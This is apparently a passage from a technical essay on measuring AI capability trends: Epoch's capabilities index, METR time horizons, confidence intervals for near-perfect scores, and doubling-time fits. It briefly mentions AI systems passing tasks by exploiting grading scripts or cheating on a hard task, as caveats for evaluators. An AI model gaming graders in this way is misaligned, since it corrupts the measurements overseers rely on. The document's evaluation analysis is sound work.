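Another way past a saturated suite is to combine many benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, from a research group that tracks AI progress, puts them on a single scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out the statistical model behind it:

expected score = 1/(1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

C is the system's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. This is an IRT curve with a whole benchmark in place of a single task. The paper assumes that a score rises roughly in line with capability, except when a benchmark is so hard that systems score about 0% or so easy that they score about 100%. The logistic curve smooths the transitions to those extremes.

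Systems that took more than one benchmark link those benchmarks to each other. If systems A and B took one benchmark, and B and C took another, B makes A and C comparable even though they share no test. This works only if B scored in the middle on both. If B got 100% on the first and 50% on the second, its capability could be anywhere above the first benchmark's range, and so could the second benchmark's difficulty. A new benchmark therefore needs to be released while some systems still fail part of the old one.

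Near saturation, small differences in score affect the capability estimate too much. With α set to 1, going from 50% to 51% corresponds to a gain of 0.04 in capability, while going from 98% to 99% corresponds to a gain of 0.70, almost 18 times as much. A few errors in the answer key could account for the change from 98% to 99%.

A score of exactly 100% corresponds to infinite capability. In 2026 Epoch AI moved the index to a Bayesian model. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) reports that the change gives better-justified uncertainty estimates and allows direct comparisons between systems. Direct comparison matters because two systems' scores share some errors. If the model misestimates a benchmark's difficulty, its capability estimates for both systems may be off in the same direction, so it can be clearer which system is more capable than their separate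 intervals suggest.

Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, reports that the Bayesian version's results still depend on clipping, which means replacing 100% with a slightly lower value. On the logit scale, 99.5% is 5.3 and 99.95% is 7.6, so two reasonable-looking choices can be far apart. Test scorers face the same choice when they decide what fraction of a point to subtract from a perfect score. Modelling the number of right answers instead of the percentage would avoid clipping and give 1,000 right answers out of 1,000 more weight than 50 out of 50.

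### Arbitrary units or human hours

In November, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) announced in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record on the index with a score of 174. The score means little by itself because the index's zero and unit are conventions, whereas a threshold of 12 hours at least refers to a kind of work. Nguyen and Fithian see a tradeoff in not needing human completion times, which lets the index include many benchmarks but makes it harder to interpret.

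The two measures broadly agree. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* used capability scores to predict METR's time horizons and got an R² of 0.753 on held-out data, compared with a median of 0.62 for single benchmarks. Some single benchmarks did better than the capability scores, but each had at most 13 systems in common with METR, so that could easily be chance. A capability score can suggest roughly where an untested system's threshold lies, but beyond METR's longest tasks there are no measured thresholds to check the estimate against.

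People also use index scores to measure the speed of progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, discusses a METR report on Anthropic that used an internal version of the index. The report found that capabilities advanced about twice as fast between October 2025 and October 2026 as in the previous twelve months.

The arbitrary units don't undermine that comparison, since changing the zero or the unit leaves the ratio of two gains the same. But the comparison assumes that a point at the top of the scale represents as much progress as a point lower down, and only the assumed logistic curve makes them equal. Lewis argues that benchmark data may only be enough to rank systems, not to measure how much better one is than another. If so, "twice as fast" has no firm meaning on any index. METR's report also relied on other evidence, but Anthropic's version of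 the index is the only measurement in it that the public can see, and most of the evidence METR found most informative is redacted.

This objection also applies to human hours. Equal ratios of human time can require unequal gains in ability, as the flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes showed. Hours are still the better unit for deciding what work to give a system, while an index is more useful for ranking systems that solve nearly every task in a timed suite.

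### Weak systems and rare successes

When a system solves nearly nothing, the test needs shorter tasks, like the few-second ones METR wrote for GPT-2. METR notes that very short tasks are harder to design and harder to time reliably with humans. A second or two spent reading the instructions can make up most of the measured time.

The alternative is to attempt the existing tasks many more times. If a system has a 1% chance of passing a task, six attempts will produce at least one pass only 6% of the time, while 300 attempts will do so 95% of the time. With a slope of 0.6, a system that passes a task 1% of the time has a threshold 14 times as long as one that passes it 0.1% of the time, but six attempts would usually produce no passes for either.

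On a task the system passes 1% of the time, about 1,000 attempts give ten passes on average and determine the logit to within about 0.3, which is half a doubling at that slope. The same precision takes only 40 attempts on a task the system passes half the time. METR's whole evaluation of a system, at six runs per task, takes roughly 1,000 runs.

Repeated attempts at one task also give no information about other tasks of the same length, so 1,000 attempts may mostly measure that task's quirks. Converting a 1% success rate into a threshold relies on the far tail of the curve, where the logistic differs most from the alternatives. Evaluators also need to read the rare passes, because a lucky guess or an exploited grading script could account for all of them. Repeated sampling works best for checking whether a system at 0% is close to passing, and for ranking weak systems on the same tasks.

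### The cost of longer tasks

The steps of a long task must depend on one another, as in debugging a complex system where each fix reveals a new problem. Bundling separate short tasks doesn't produce a long one. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people could work on them in parallel.

Long tasks are expensive to time. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* says many academics were shocked in 2024 that the GPQA science questions cost $100,000, and estimates that timing people on 50 new 32-hour tasks would cost more than ten times as much.

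For a system with a threshold near 32 hours and a known slope of 0.6, 50 such tasks would be enough to estimate the threshold to within a factor of about 1.9 in either direction, at 95% confidence. With twelve tasks, the factor would be about 3.7. Both figures assume the tasks are independent, so 50 tasks from a handful of families would give a less precise estimate.

Validation adds to the work of building harder tasks. The surest way to check that a 32-hour task is solvable and that its grading script accepts a correct solution is to have someone solve it, which takes most of a working week. Changing the instructions may require another full attempt. Builders who skip validation risk counting broken tasks as failures by the system, which matters most when a strong system has few other failures.

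A builder could ask experts to estimate how long each task takes people, pay people to attempt about ten tasks chosen at random, and use their times to correct the other estimates. This may be a better use of the money than two timed attempts at every task. Random errors in the estimates partly cancel over 50 tasks, but a bias shared by all the estimates doesn't, so some timed attempts are needed to correct it. The savings could go towards checking that the other tasks work, or towards more task families.

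## Reporting uncertainty and results beyond the last task

Long tasks are expensive to build, so evaluators will often have to report on systems that pass nearly everything. Such results can set a lower limit on a threshold but no upper limit. Some common ways of calculating an interval hide this, and others fail altogether.

### Intervals from a fitted curve

The quickest way to calculate an interval is to add and subtract 1.96 standard errors from the estimated log threshold. In the original ten-task example, where the system fails at 64 minutes and passes at 128, the standard error is 0.90 doublings, so the 95% interval runs from 27 minutes to 5.2 hours.

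This method fails under separation, for example when the system passes every task up to 32 minutes and fails every task of 64 minutes or more. The standard error then depends on when the fitting software stops iterating. If it stops at a slope of 5 per doubling of task length, the interval is 22 to 93 minutes. If it stops at a slope of 20, which fits slightly better, the interval is 2 seconds to 940 hours.

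A profile-likelihood interval avoids standard errors. The analyst fixes the threshold at a candidate value, finds the best-fitting slope for that value, and records the log-likelihood. The 95% interval contains every candidate whose log-likelihood is within 1.92 of the maximum. In the original example, the interval runs from 22 minutes to 19 hours. The upper end is much higher than before because a shallow curve with a long threshold fits the results fairly well. For the clean split, the interval is 21 to 97 minutes, even though the slope has no finite estimate. For ten passes out of ten, the log-likelihood never falls as the threshold rises, so the interval correctly has no upper end.

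However, the cutoff of 1.92 comes from large-sample theory. With ten passes and a slope of 0.6, it puts the lower end of the interval at 7.4 hours. That rules out a threshold of 5 hours, even though a system with that threshold would pass all ten tasks 8% of the time. The cutoff also assumes independent, equally weighted results, so it doesn't apply to METR's weighted log-likelihood.

Fieller's interval is designed for ratios, and the log threshold is the ratio −a/c. Edgar Fieller described the method in 1940 in work on standardizing insulin, when biologists measured a batch's strength by its effect on animals. Toxicologists later used it to put an interval around the dose that kills half the animals, which is a 50% threshold with dose in place of human time.

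At the true threshold, a + c log₂ h equals zero. Fieller's method keeps every h for which

|a + c log₂ h| ≤ 1.96 × (standard error of a + c log₂ h)

If the slope is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, the interval is bounded and usually extends further on one side of the estimate. Otherwise it is unbounded, because the data are compatible with a flat curve, which has no threshold.

In the original example, the slope is 1.27 with a standard error of 0.86, so the 95% Fieller interval includes every possible threshold. At 80% confidence, the interval runs from 21 minutes to 9.4 hours.

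| 95% interval | Fails at 64 minutes, passes at 128 | Clean split between 32 and 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error | 27 minutes to 5.2 hours | depends on when the software stops |
| Profile likelihood | 22 minutes to 19 hours | 21 to 97 minutes |
| Fieller | any threshold | any threshold |

Fieller's interval is too wide here because it relies on standard errors, which become too large when the curve is steep and there are few data. Setting the slope to zero lowers the log-likelihood by 3.6, nearly twice the drop needed to reject a flat curve. The toxin experiment that Gelman and colleagues analysed has the same problem. Its slope was 10.2 with a standard error of 6.4, so the Fieller interval for the lethal dose is unbounded, even though none of the five animals given the lowest dose died and all five given the highest dose did. For small sets of independent results, profile likelihood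 is the better choice.

### Resampling families, tasks and attempts

METR's bootstrap allows for dependence among results by resampling task families, then tasks, then attempts. For each resample, it recalculates the family weights and refits the curve, as METR's March analysis describes. The middle 95% of the fitted thresholds form the interval.

The interval mostly shows how much the estimate would have changed if METR had built other tasks of the same kind. In METR's January note, one of the time horizon paper's main authors admitted having no idea whether Claude Opus 4.5's true time horizon was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. The estimate at the time was 4 hours 49 minutes.

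METR's interval doesn't cover a change to a different kind of task. *WeirdML Time Horizons*, which applies METR's idea to another benchmark and resamples its tasks, estimates a time horizon of 14.5 hours for GPT-5, with an interval of 8.6 to 24.1 hours, while METR's January suite gave 3.6 hours. METR's interval also leaves out errors in the human times. ErnestScribbler found that including them would widen it by 14%.

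A bootstrap can't measure the uncertainty in a perfect score. Every resample of ten passes is ten passes, so the method shows no variation even though the true threshold is highly uncertain. With a near-perfect score, the upper end of a 95% interval is infinite if more than 2.5% of resamples contain no failures. With 80 families, that happens whenever all the failures come from three families or fewer. A finite upper end requires failures in at least four families, and even then it may depend on the assumed curve far beyond the longest task.

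Cotra cites an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, around an estimate of 12 hours. The lower end is less than half the estimate, and the upper end is more than five times it. METR's longest task takes 30 hours, so the data support "at least 5 hours" much better than "at most 66 hours".

Separate intervals also exaggerate the uncertainty about which of two systems is better, because both systems attempted the same tasks and their errors are correlated. If each log threshold has a standard error of one doubling and the correlation is 0.7, the difference has a standard error of about 0.8 doublings, compared with 1.4 if the errors were independent. METR resamples each system separately, so the smaller figure can't be calculated from its published intervals. An analyst comparing two systems should refit both to the same resampled tasks and record the difference each time.

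### A lower bound for ten passes out of ten

For a perfect score, an analyst can calculate a lower bound directly. The probability of passing all ten tasks is the product of the ten chances of success:

P(all pass) = Π 1/(1 + exp(−s(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

The probability of ten passes rises with the threshold h. The one-sided 95% lower bound is the h at which this probability equals 5%, since any lower threshold would make ten passes less likely than that.

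If the slope is 0.6 and the threshold is 3.8 hours, the system has a 33% chance of passing the 512-minute task, a 47% chance at 256 minutes and a 62% chance at 128 minutes. Its chances are higher still on the seven shorter tasks. Multiplying all ten gives a 5% chance that it passes every task. The table shows the same calculation for other slopes, alongside the estimates from Warm's method.

| Slope per doubling | 95% lower bound | Warm's point estimate |
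|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 5.1 hours | 218 hours |
| 0.6 | 3.8 hours | 54 hours |
| 1.2 | 3.7 hours | 17.5 hours |

The bounds differ by a factor of only 1.4, even though the point estimates differ by a factor of more than 12. For a system with a 3.8-hour threshold, a steeper curve makes the longest tasks harder and the shorter ones easier, and the two effects roughly cancel. The bound is lowest, at 3.5 hours, when the slope is about 0.85. An analyst without a good source for the slope can therefore report "above 3.5 hours", assuming only that the curve is logistic.

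The bound is below 8.5 hours, the length of the longest task the system passed, because a single pass at that length could be luck. The bound also depends heavily on the hardest tasks. If a reviewer finds that the system cheated on the 512-minute task and removes it, the bound with a slope of 0.6 falls from 3.8 hours to 1.9 hours. If the reviewer counts the task as a failure instead, the bound falls to 80 minutes. With nine passes, there is also a 95% upper bound of about 650 hours, which is too high to be useful.

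If the system fails all ten tasks, the same method gives a 95% upper bound of about 2.3 minutes on its threshold, whether the slope is 0.6 or 1.2.

### Repeated attempts are not new tasks

One system's attempts at the same task usually have the same outcome. A system that knows the method a task requires will probably succeed every time, and one that is misled by the instructions once will probably be misled again. Nguyen and Fithian's second model allows for this by including a correlation between attempts, which can have a large effect on a bound. Suppose a system passes all six attempts at each of the ten tasks, and the slope is 0.6. Their formula for correlated attempts gives these lower bounds.

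| Correlation between attempts | 95% lower bound |
|---|---|
| 0 | 44 hours |
| 0.5 | 13 hours |
| 0.8 | 6.3 hours |
| 1 | 3.8 hours |

Counting the sixty passes as independent gives a bound more than eleven times as high as counting each task once. Without a good estimate of the correlation, counting each task once is safer. Extra attempts still help show whether a pass was a fluke.

### When a few tasks decide the result

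The statements and solutions of 34 of METR's 228 tasks are public. Leaving those tasks out moved most systems' 50% thresholds up or down by 5 to 10%. It cut Opus 4.6's threshold by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes, mainly because it removed the system's high scores on RE-Bench.

Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that Opus 4.6 had memorised the RE-Bench ones, which makes leaked solutions a less likely explanation for the higher estimate. METR also noted that these problems involve optimisation, which Opus 4.6 seems to do especially well, so the higher estimate may partly reflect one narrow strength. Both estimates lie within the 5.3-to-66-hour interval, but a reader who saw only "12 hours" would not know that the estimate could change this much.

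The early estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet depended instead on its failures on tasks two to four hours long. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the suite had only six tasks of that length, most of them cybersecurity contests. The critic suspects that Anthropic had been cautious about cybersecurity training because of potential misuse. If so, the 59-minute threshold partly reflected that caution. This is speculation, but results from six tasks, mostly on one subject, can't rule it out.

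The estimate has held up well. The first version of METR's paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), estimated the system's threshold at around 50 minutes in its abstract, and METR's estimate using a larger suite was 60 minutes. This agreement makes the threshold more credible, but estimates from a new suite won't necessarily match every earlier one so closely.

A commenter on the critique described a way to calculate intervals that reveals such gaps. At each task length, the commenter estimated the success rate from tasks of similar length and included that length in the interval if the data could not rule out a rate of 50%. The resulting intervals were somewhat wider than METR's, because a logistic curve also uses data from tasks far from the threshold. If a suite has too few tasks near the threshold, this method gives a wide or open-ended interval instead of relying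 on the curve to fill the gap.

### Publishing bounds and leaving estimates out

METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on the task suite it used before its November update, but it didn't say in that notice what the data supported. Readers can also easily mistake "unreliable above 16 hours" for "above 16 hours". If a system's point estimate is 20 hours and its lower bound is 8, the data support the claim "at least 8 hours".

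Another option is to publish no estimate. METR's policy is to publish a time horizon once the system is public and METR has an estimate it can "stand behind". Its page listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent systems without one. METR also skips systems because staff time is limited, and it warns readers not to treat the chart as a complete record of the most capable systems. A reader can't tell from the list alone whether METR skipped a system or tested it and found the estimate too unstable.

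Withholding unstable estimates keeps bad numbers from readers, but it biases the remaining set because the strongest systems are the most likely to produce unstable estimates. For example, an evaluator might use the ten tasks with a slope of 0.6 and drop every perfect score.

| True 50% threshold | Chance that the evaluator drops the result |
|---|---|
| 8.5 hours | 18% |
| 34 hours | 54% |
| 137 hours | 82% |

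If the evaluator drops perfect scores, every remaining result has at least one failure. The highest possible estimate is then about 15 hours, from nine passes, so every published estimate for the 34-hour system would be less than half its true threshold. Dropping zero scores also makes weak systems look better, because only results with at least one pass remain.

Rules that exclude systems with a low fitted slope, such as METR's minimum of 0.25 per doubling in its study of other benchmarks, can cause the same bias. They make sense when human time doesn't predict success, but a strong system's curve can also look flat because it has failed only a few easy tasks. Evaluators should set these rules before seeing the results, list every excluded system, and publish a bound for each one where the data support it. Analysts can then use those bounds when fitting a trend.

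### A template for a published estimate

The entries below are for the invented system that passed all ten tasks.

| Item | What to publish |
|---|---|
| System | Exact version, scaffold, token limit and test dates |
| Task suite | Version 1: ten tasks from ten families, 1 to 512 minutes |
| Results | 10 passes, no failures, one attempt per task; a reviewer read every run |
| 50% threshold | Above 3.8 hours (one-sided 95% bound); no upper bound |
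| 80% threshold | Above 46 minutes (same method) |
| Assumptions | Logistic curve; slope of 0.6 per doubling, taken from other systems on the same suite |
| Other slopes | 50% bound: 5.1 hours at 0.4 and 3.7 hours at 1.2; 80% bound: 28 minutes at 0.4 and 99 minutes at 1.2 |
| Most influential task | Without the 512-minute task, the 50% bound is 1.9 hours |
| Human times | Which ones are measurements and which are estimates; the bounds treat them all as exact |
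| Exclusions | Every system tested but not reported, with the reason |

For a system with enough failures to support a point estimate, the evaluator should add the following:

- the estimate and its interval, with the method used and the sources of error it covers
- the number of families that contain failures
- the share of resamples with no failures, and the share where success rises with task length
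- raw success rates for each band of task lengths, with the number of tasks in each
- the estimate without each of the most influential families, and the estimate from private tasks only

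## What the extremes do to trend lines

The newest systems are at the end of the trend line and have the least certain thresholds. An error in those thresholds that hardly affects a growth rate measured over three years can double one measured over six months.

### Fitting a doubling time

METR takes the logarithm of each leading system's threshold and fits a straight line against release date by least squares, which minimises the sum of the squared vertical distances from the points to the line. With d for the release date in months, the line is

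log₂ h = α + βd

The slope β is the number of doublings per month, so the doubling time is 1/β. With natural logarithms, the doubling time is log 2 divided by the slope. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) applies this to METR's 80% thresholds from February 2019 to November 2025 and gets a doubling time of 6.8 months. Putting the slope's confidence limits into the same formula gives an interval of 6.0 to 7.8 months.

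An interval of this kind reflects how far the points scatter around the line, but not errors that the points share. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) also note that METR's regression treats the fitted thresholds as true values. It therefore gives a threshold from a nearly saturated suite the same weight as one from the middle of the range.

If every threshold is too high by the same factor c, the fitted line becomes

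log₂(ch) = log₂ c + α + βd

The line moves up by log₂ c and its slope stays the same, so the doubling time doesn't change. This is why ErnestScribbler's reanalysis changed thresholds much more than doubling times.

An error that grows with capability does change the slope. Suppose the fitted threshold is A times h^q instead of h. Then

log₂(Ah^q) = log₂ A + qα + qβd

and the doubling time is 1/(qβ). If q is above 1, the chart is stretched vertically and growth looks faster than it is.

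METR's accidental slope penalty had this effect, and so does noise in the human times. In the invented suite where every human time was an estimate, it stretched log thresholds by a factor of about 1.25. That would make a true doubling time of 5 months look like 4 months.

A new task suite can also make a trend line steeper by spreading the thresholds further apart. For the seven systems with both an old and a new threshold in METR's comparison, the log thresholds are spread 1.27 times as widely on the new suite. On the old suite, the doubling time for systems released since 2023 was 165 days. Dividing that by 1.27 gives 130 days, and METR measured 131 on the new suite. So close a match is partly coincidence, since the two trends use slightly different sets of systems. It still suggests that most of the apparent speed-up came from the change of tasks, though nobody knows which suite has the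 right spread.

### Three years against a few months

Two systems show how much the length of the window matters. GPT-4, released in March 2023, has a threshold of about 4 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, has one of about 12 hours. The threshold rose by log₂(720/4), or 7.5 doublings, in 35 months, which gives a doubling time of 4.7 months.

The 95% interval for Opus 4.6's threshold runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. The lower end gives a doubling time of 5.5 months and the upper end 3.5 months, so a 12-fold uncertainty in the threshold produces only a 1.6-fold uncertainty in the doubling time. Including GPT-4's interval of 1.6 to 6.9 minutes widens the doubling-time range to about 3.4 to 5.9 months if the two errors are independent.

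Corrections to the threshold change the doubling time even less. Before METR removed the penalty, Opus 4.6's threshold was 14.5 hours, which gives a doubling time of 4.5 months. The estimate of 7 hours 38 minutes, which corrects for noise in the measured times humans took on the tasks, gives 5.1 months.

The conclusion that growth was fast over these three years doesn't depend on the fitted curve either. For the doubling time to be as long as a year, Opus 4.6's threshold would have to be about 30 minutes. Cotra counted 19 software tasks in METR's suite that should take a person more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, which a system with a 30-minute threshold would be unlikely to do.

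Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 were released two and a half months apart. The threshold rose from just under 5 hours to 12, which gives a doubling time of about two months. Across Opus 4.6's interval, the doubling time ranges from three weeks to more than a year and a half, even when the Opus 4.5 threshold is treated as exact. The two systems' errors are correlated, which reduces the uncertainty somewhat, but not enough to make two months a usable estimate.

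A regression through more systems has the same weakness over a short window. The next table assumes a true doubling time of 4 months, a new leading system every 3 months, and independent errors of half a doubling in each threshold, about the size METR reported for GPT-5. The last column gives the fitted doubling time if every threshold is exact except the newest, which is twice its true value.

| Window | Systems | 95% range for the doubling time | Newest threshold doubled |
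|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 3 | 2.1 to 53 months | 2.4 months |
| 12 months | 5 | 2.8 to 6.8 months | 3.2 months |
| 36 months | 13 | 3.6 to 4.4 months | 3.8 months |

Published estimates for 2025 varied in a similar way. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at around 135 days for 2025, 185 days for 2024 and 210 days historically. After METR's January 2026 update, *METR Time Horizons* put the doubling time at about three months using only systems from 2025, and four months using systems from 2024 and 2025. The estimate for 2025 had fallen by about a third with a few more systems and a revised task suite.

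A commenter on that post noticed that Opus 4.6's 80% threshold lay close to a straight line through those of o3 and GPT-5.2, while its 50% threshold had jumped. Others took this as a sign that noise had inflated the latest 50% estimates, and one reported that some METR staff thought so too. This is plausible, because anything that flattens a strong system's curve tends to raise the 50% threshold and lower the 80% one. But if the curve is too flat, the 80% threshold is wrong as well, so we can't rely on it to determine the true growth rate.

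### Entering bounds in the trend

Some systems have only a lower bound on their capability threshold. Dropping them from the trend line biases the growth estimate downwards, and plotting them as points requires a value that the results don't provide.

The alternative is to treat each bound as a censored observation, as survival analysis does with people who stopped before finishing a task. The analyst chooses the α and β that maximise

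Σ log f(log₂ h − α − βd) + Σ log P(e > log₂ L − α − βd)

The first sum covers systems with an estimated threshold h, and f is the probability density of the errors around the line. The second covers systems whose threshold is known only to exceed L, and e is a random error from the same distribution. A system in the second sum pulls the line up if the line passes below L, but has almost no effect on the fit if the line passes well above L.

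For example, suppose four systems come out six months apart with thresholds of 30 minutes, 1 hour, 2 hours and 4 hours, each with a standard error of half a doubling. Two more systems follow at the same pace and pass all ten tasks in a suite. These are the tasks from the running example, each made four times as long, so the longest takes 34 hours. With a slope of 0.6 per doubling, each perfect score gives a lower bound of about 15 hours, while Warm's method gives a point estimate of 216 hours.

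| Treatment of the two perfect scores | Doubling time (months) |
|---|---|
| Left out | 6.0 |
| Plotted at the lower bound, 15 hours | 5.6 |
| Plotted at the longest task, 34 hours | 4.5 |
| Plotted at Warm's estimate, 216 hours | 3.1 |
| Censored at 15 hours | 4.8 |

The choice changes the doubling time by a factor of almost two. The four measured thresholds alone are compatible with doubling times from 4.2 to 10.7 months, and the perfect scores are good evidence against the slow end of that range. At 6 months per doubling, the fifth system would have a threshold of 8 hours and only about a 1% chance of passing all ten tasks.

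Censoring isn't quite right, because it treats a 95% bound as certain. A better fit replaces the second sum with the log probability of the ten passes, given the threshold the line predicts. Here that gives 4.6 months. This fit still needs a slope for the success curve, but not a point estimate for a system that passed every task.

When systems have point estimates, a trend fit can give more weight to the more precise ones. The usual weight is 1/(σ² + τ²), where σ is the standard error of the log threshold and τ is the scatter of true thresholds around the line. METR's intervals imply a σ of about 0.5 doublings for GPT-5 and 0.9 for Opus 4.6. If τ is 0.5 doublings, Opus 4.6 gets about half the weight of GPT-5. It would get less than a third if τ were left out, because leaving τ out amounts to assuming that any departure from the line is measurement error.

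Weighting leaves two problems. Opus 4.6's interval extends 1.2 doublings below the estimate and 2.5 above, and a single standard error can't represent that asymmetry. The systems' errors are also correlated because they attempted the same tasks. An analyst can handle both problems by resampling the tasks once for all systems, refitting every threshold and the trend line, and repeating this many times. When a system passes every task in a resample, its threshold enters that trend fit as a lower bound.

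### From seven months to 3.6

METR's published doubling times have shortened with each revision. The table converts days to months.

| Estimate | Doubling time (months) | Interval (months) |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025, systems since 2019 | about 7 | |
| January 2026, old suite, systems since 2023 | 5.4 | 4.2 to 6.9 |
| January 2026, new suite, systems since 2023 | 4.3 | 3.5 to 5.3 |
| November 2026, harder tasks | 3.6 | 2.1 to 4.9 |

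*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* estimated a doubling time of seven months and suggested that growth might have sped up in 2024. METR's January update left the doubling time since 2019 unchanged at 196 days. It couldn't have changed much, because METR had to reuse the old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. For systems since 2024, the doubling time fell from 109 days on the old suite to 89 days on the new one, but METR gave no interval for either figure.

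The November figure of 3.6 months comes from Kinniment and colleagues. Its interval excludes 7 months, so growth has been faster than the original long-run trend. But the interval includes both 4.3 and 2.9 months, the January estimates for systems since 2023 and since 2024, so the figure can't show on its own whether growth has sped up or slowed since then.

Other researchers quickly adopt these numbers. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), which models AI speeding up its own development, uses METR's 131-day doubling time to derive a time-horizon growth rate of 1.93 a year, in natural-log units. Its range of 1.57 to 2.36 comes from METR's interval of 107 to 161 days. The trend since 2019 would have given 1.29, so the choice of window changes the growth rate by more than the stated uncertainty does. The paper uses the recent trend because developers have applied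 leading systems to research only in recent years.

METR also naively extended its November trend, which reaches a threshold of 200 hours, or five 40-hour weeks, in July 2027. That date is consistent with METR's estimate of up to 27 hours for the best public systems on its new tasks with checkable answers. Going from 27 to 200 hours takes 2.9 doublings, or 10.4 months at 3.6 months each, so the trend line would have to pass 27 hours in about September 2026. That is reasonable for a chart that was published in November and plots systems by release date.

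The date could fall anywhere from March to November 2027, depending on the growth rate. Starting from 27 hours in September 2026, the threshold reaches 200 hours in March if it doubles every 2.1 months, and in November if it doubles every 4.9 months. The same growth rates put the threshold in July 2027 anywhere from about 120 to 840 hours. If the 27-hour figure is wrong by a factor of two, the central date moves by another 3.6 months in either direction. These estimates assume that growth stays exponential, which can be checked only if someone can build long enough tasks.

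Cotra's forecasts show how strongly one uncertain threshold can affect such dates. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours, with an 80th percentile of 40 hours. In March, after METR's estimate for Opus 4.6, Cotra guessed that systems would pass 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could still measure it. METR's November estimate of 27 hours is close to the January median and nearly two doublings short of 100 hours. The comparison is loose because the tasks have changed and Cotra's March guess was about tasks like those in the old suite.

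Redefining the threshold can change the growth rate far more than changing the window does. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* defines a system's horizon as the longest task length at which it is more reliable than METR's human participants. This horizon doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the 50% threshold over the same period.

The new horizon is the point where two lines cross. If the logits of success are a + c log₂ t for the system and A + C log₂ t for people, they cross at

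log₂ t = (a − A)/(C − c)

People's success rate falls slowly with task length. The crossing point is calculated by dividing by the difference between a system's slope and theirs, so it rises without limit as that difference approaches zero. This could cause much of the very fast growth, so the measure is a poor basis for predicting a date.

### Which curve the growth follows

Fitting a straight line on a logarithmic chart assumes exponential growth. METR reported an R² of 0.98 for its straight-line fit, but because the thresholds range from seconds to hours, a slightly curved line could fit just as well.

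In *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, Jonas Moss fitted four paths for ability over time. One was a straight line, which corresponds to exponential growth in the threshold. Two could accelerate, and the last levelled off. Their scores for predicting held-out results differed by at most about 6 points, too little to choose between them. The straight line gave a doubling time of 4.3 months, with a 95% interval of 3.7 to 5.1.

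The forecasts differ much more than the fits. Systems reach a one-month threshold in September 2028 and a 125-year threshold in July 2032 on the straight line. On a quadratic curve, those dates are November 2027 and December 2029. The curve that levels off almost never reaches either threshold. Moss also tried a curve that goes to infinity at a finite date, but the data barely changed the prior estimate of that date.

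A METR researcher replied that the older data, which go back to GPT-2, should rule out some of these shapes, and expected a straight line or a slightly accelerating curve to fit best. This was a good test to propose, but the result supported Moss. When Moss added the older systems, the scores came even closer together, within about 3 points, and a visible kink appeared that no single smooth curve followed well.

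Ge and colleagues reached a more sceptical conclusion by fitting an S-shaped curve to the thresholds in minutes, without taking logarithms. The curve's inflection point, where growth begins to slow, fell on 6 June 2025. The curve had a mean squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. But squared errors in minutes depend almost entirely on the few highest thresholds, and the S-curve has an extra parameter. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the fit is in-sample and say they wanted to show how fragile the exponential forecasts are, not to make their own.

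An S-curve of this kind levels off at twice its height at the inflection point. Leading systems had thresholds of under two hours in June 2025, so this curve implies a ceiling of under four hours. Even the lower end of Opus 4.6's interval, 5.3 hours, is above that. METR had already explained that such fits fail because the early part of an S-curve looks exponential, so small differences in the data can move the ceiling enormously.

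Ge and colleagues also propose a model that multiplies two S-curves, one for the underlying language model and one for reasoning, meaning the extended working that newer systems do before they answer. In this model, overall growth can look exponential as long as new techniques replace those that are levelling off. Their fit put the inflection point for reasoning in June 2026. METR's November trend shows no sign of a slowdown, which counts against that date but not against the idea that growth depends on a supply of new techniques.

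### Testing for acceleration

To show that growth has sped up, an analyst must compare two slopes, which is harder than estimating one. Suppose, as before, that five leading systems come out over each of two separate 12-month windows, with errors of half a doubling. The doubling time would have to fall from 4 months to about 2.5 for the change to be statistically significant at the 95% level.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fits eight curves to the systems released up to a given date, measures how well each predicts later systems, then moves the date forward and repeats. This is more demanding than comparing slopes by eye. The curves range from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. Before comparing them, Epoch AI chose prediction error over the following six months as its main measure.

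Three of the four metrics Epoch AI analysed showed strong evidence of acceleration relative to a single straight line from 2023 onwards: the logarithm of METR's 50% threshold, Epoch AI's own capabilities index and an index of mathematics benchmarks. The best predictor across the three was a pair of lines, one for reasoning systems and one for the rest. Reasoning systems had a one-off jump and then improved about two to three times as fast as the rest. Several other accelerating curves predicted nearly as well on individual metrics, so Epoch AI couldn't determine a growth rate.

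The remaining metric, based on the WeirdML benchmark, showed no acceleration. Systems get five attempts to submit working code, without outside tools, a setting that recent training hasn't focused on. The metric also has only about a year of data from before reasoning systems, so a real acceleration could have gone undetected.

This is better evidence than a steeper line through the latest few points, because the analysts tested each curve on systems they hadn't used to fit it. It supports a change of pace around 2024, when reasoning systems arrived, at least in programming and mathematics. But the prediction windows overlap and contain few systems, and the analysts already knew reasoning systems had arrived when they chose to give them a separate line. The test also ended in April 2026, so it provides little evidence about acceleration during the past year.

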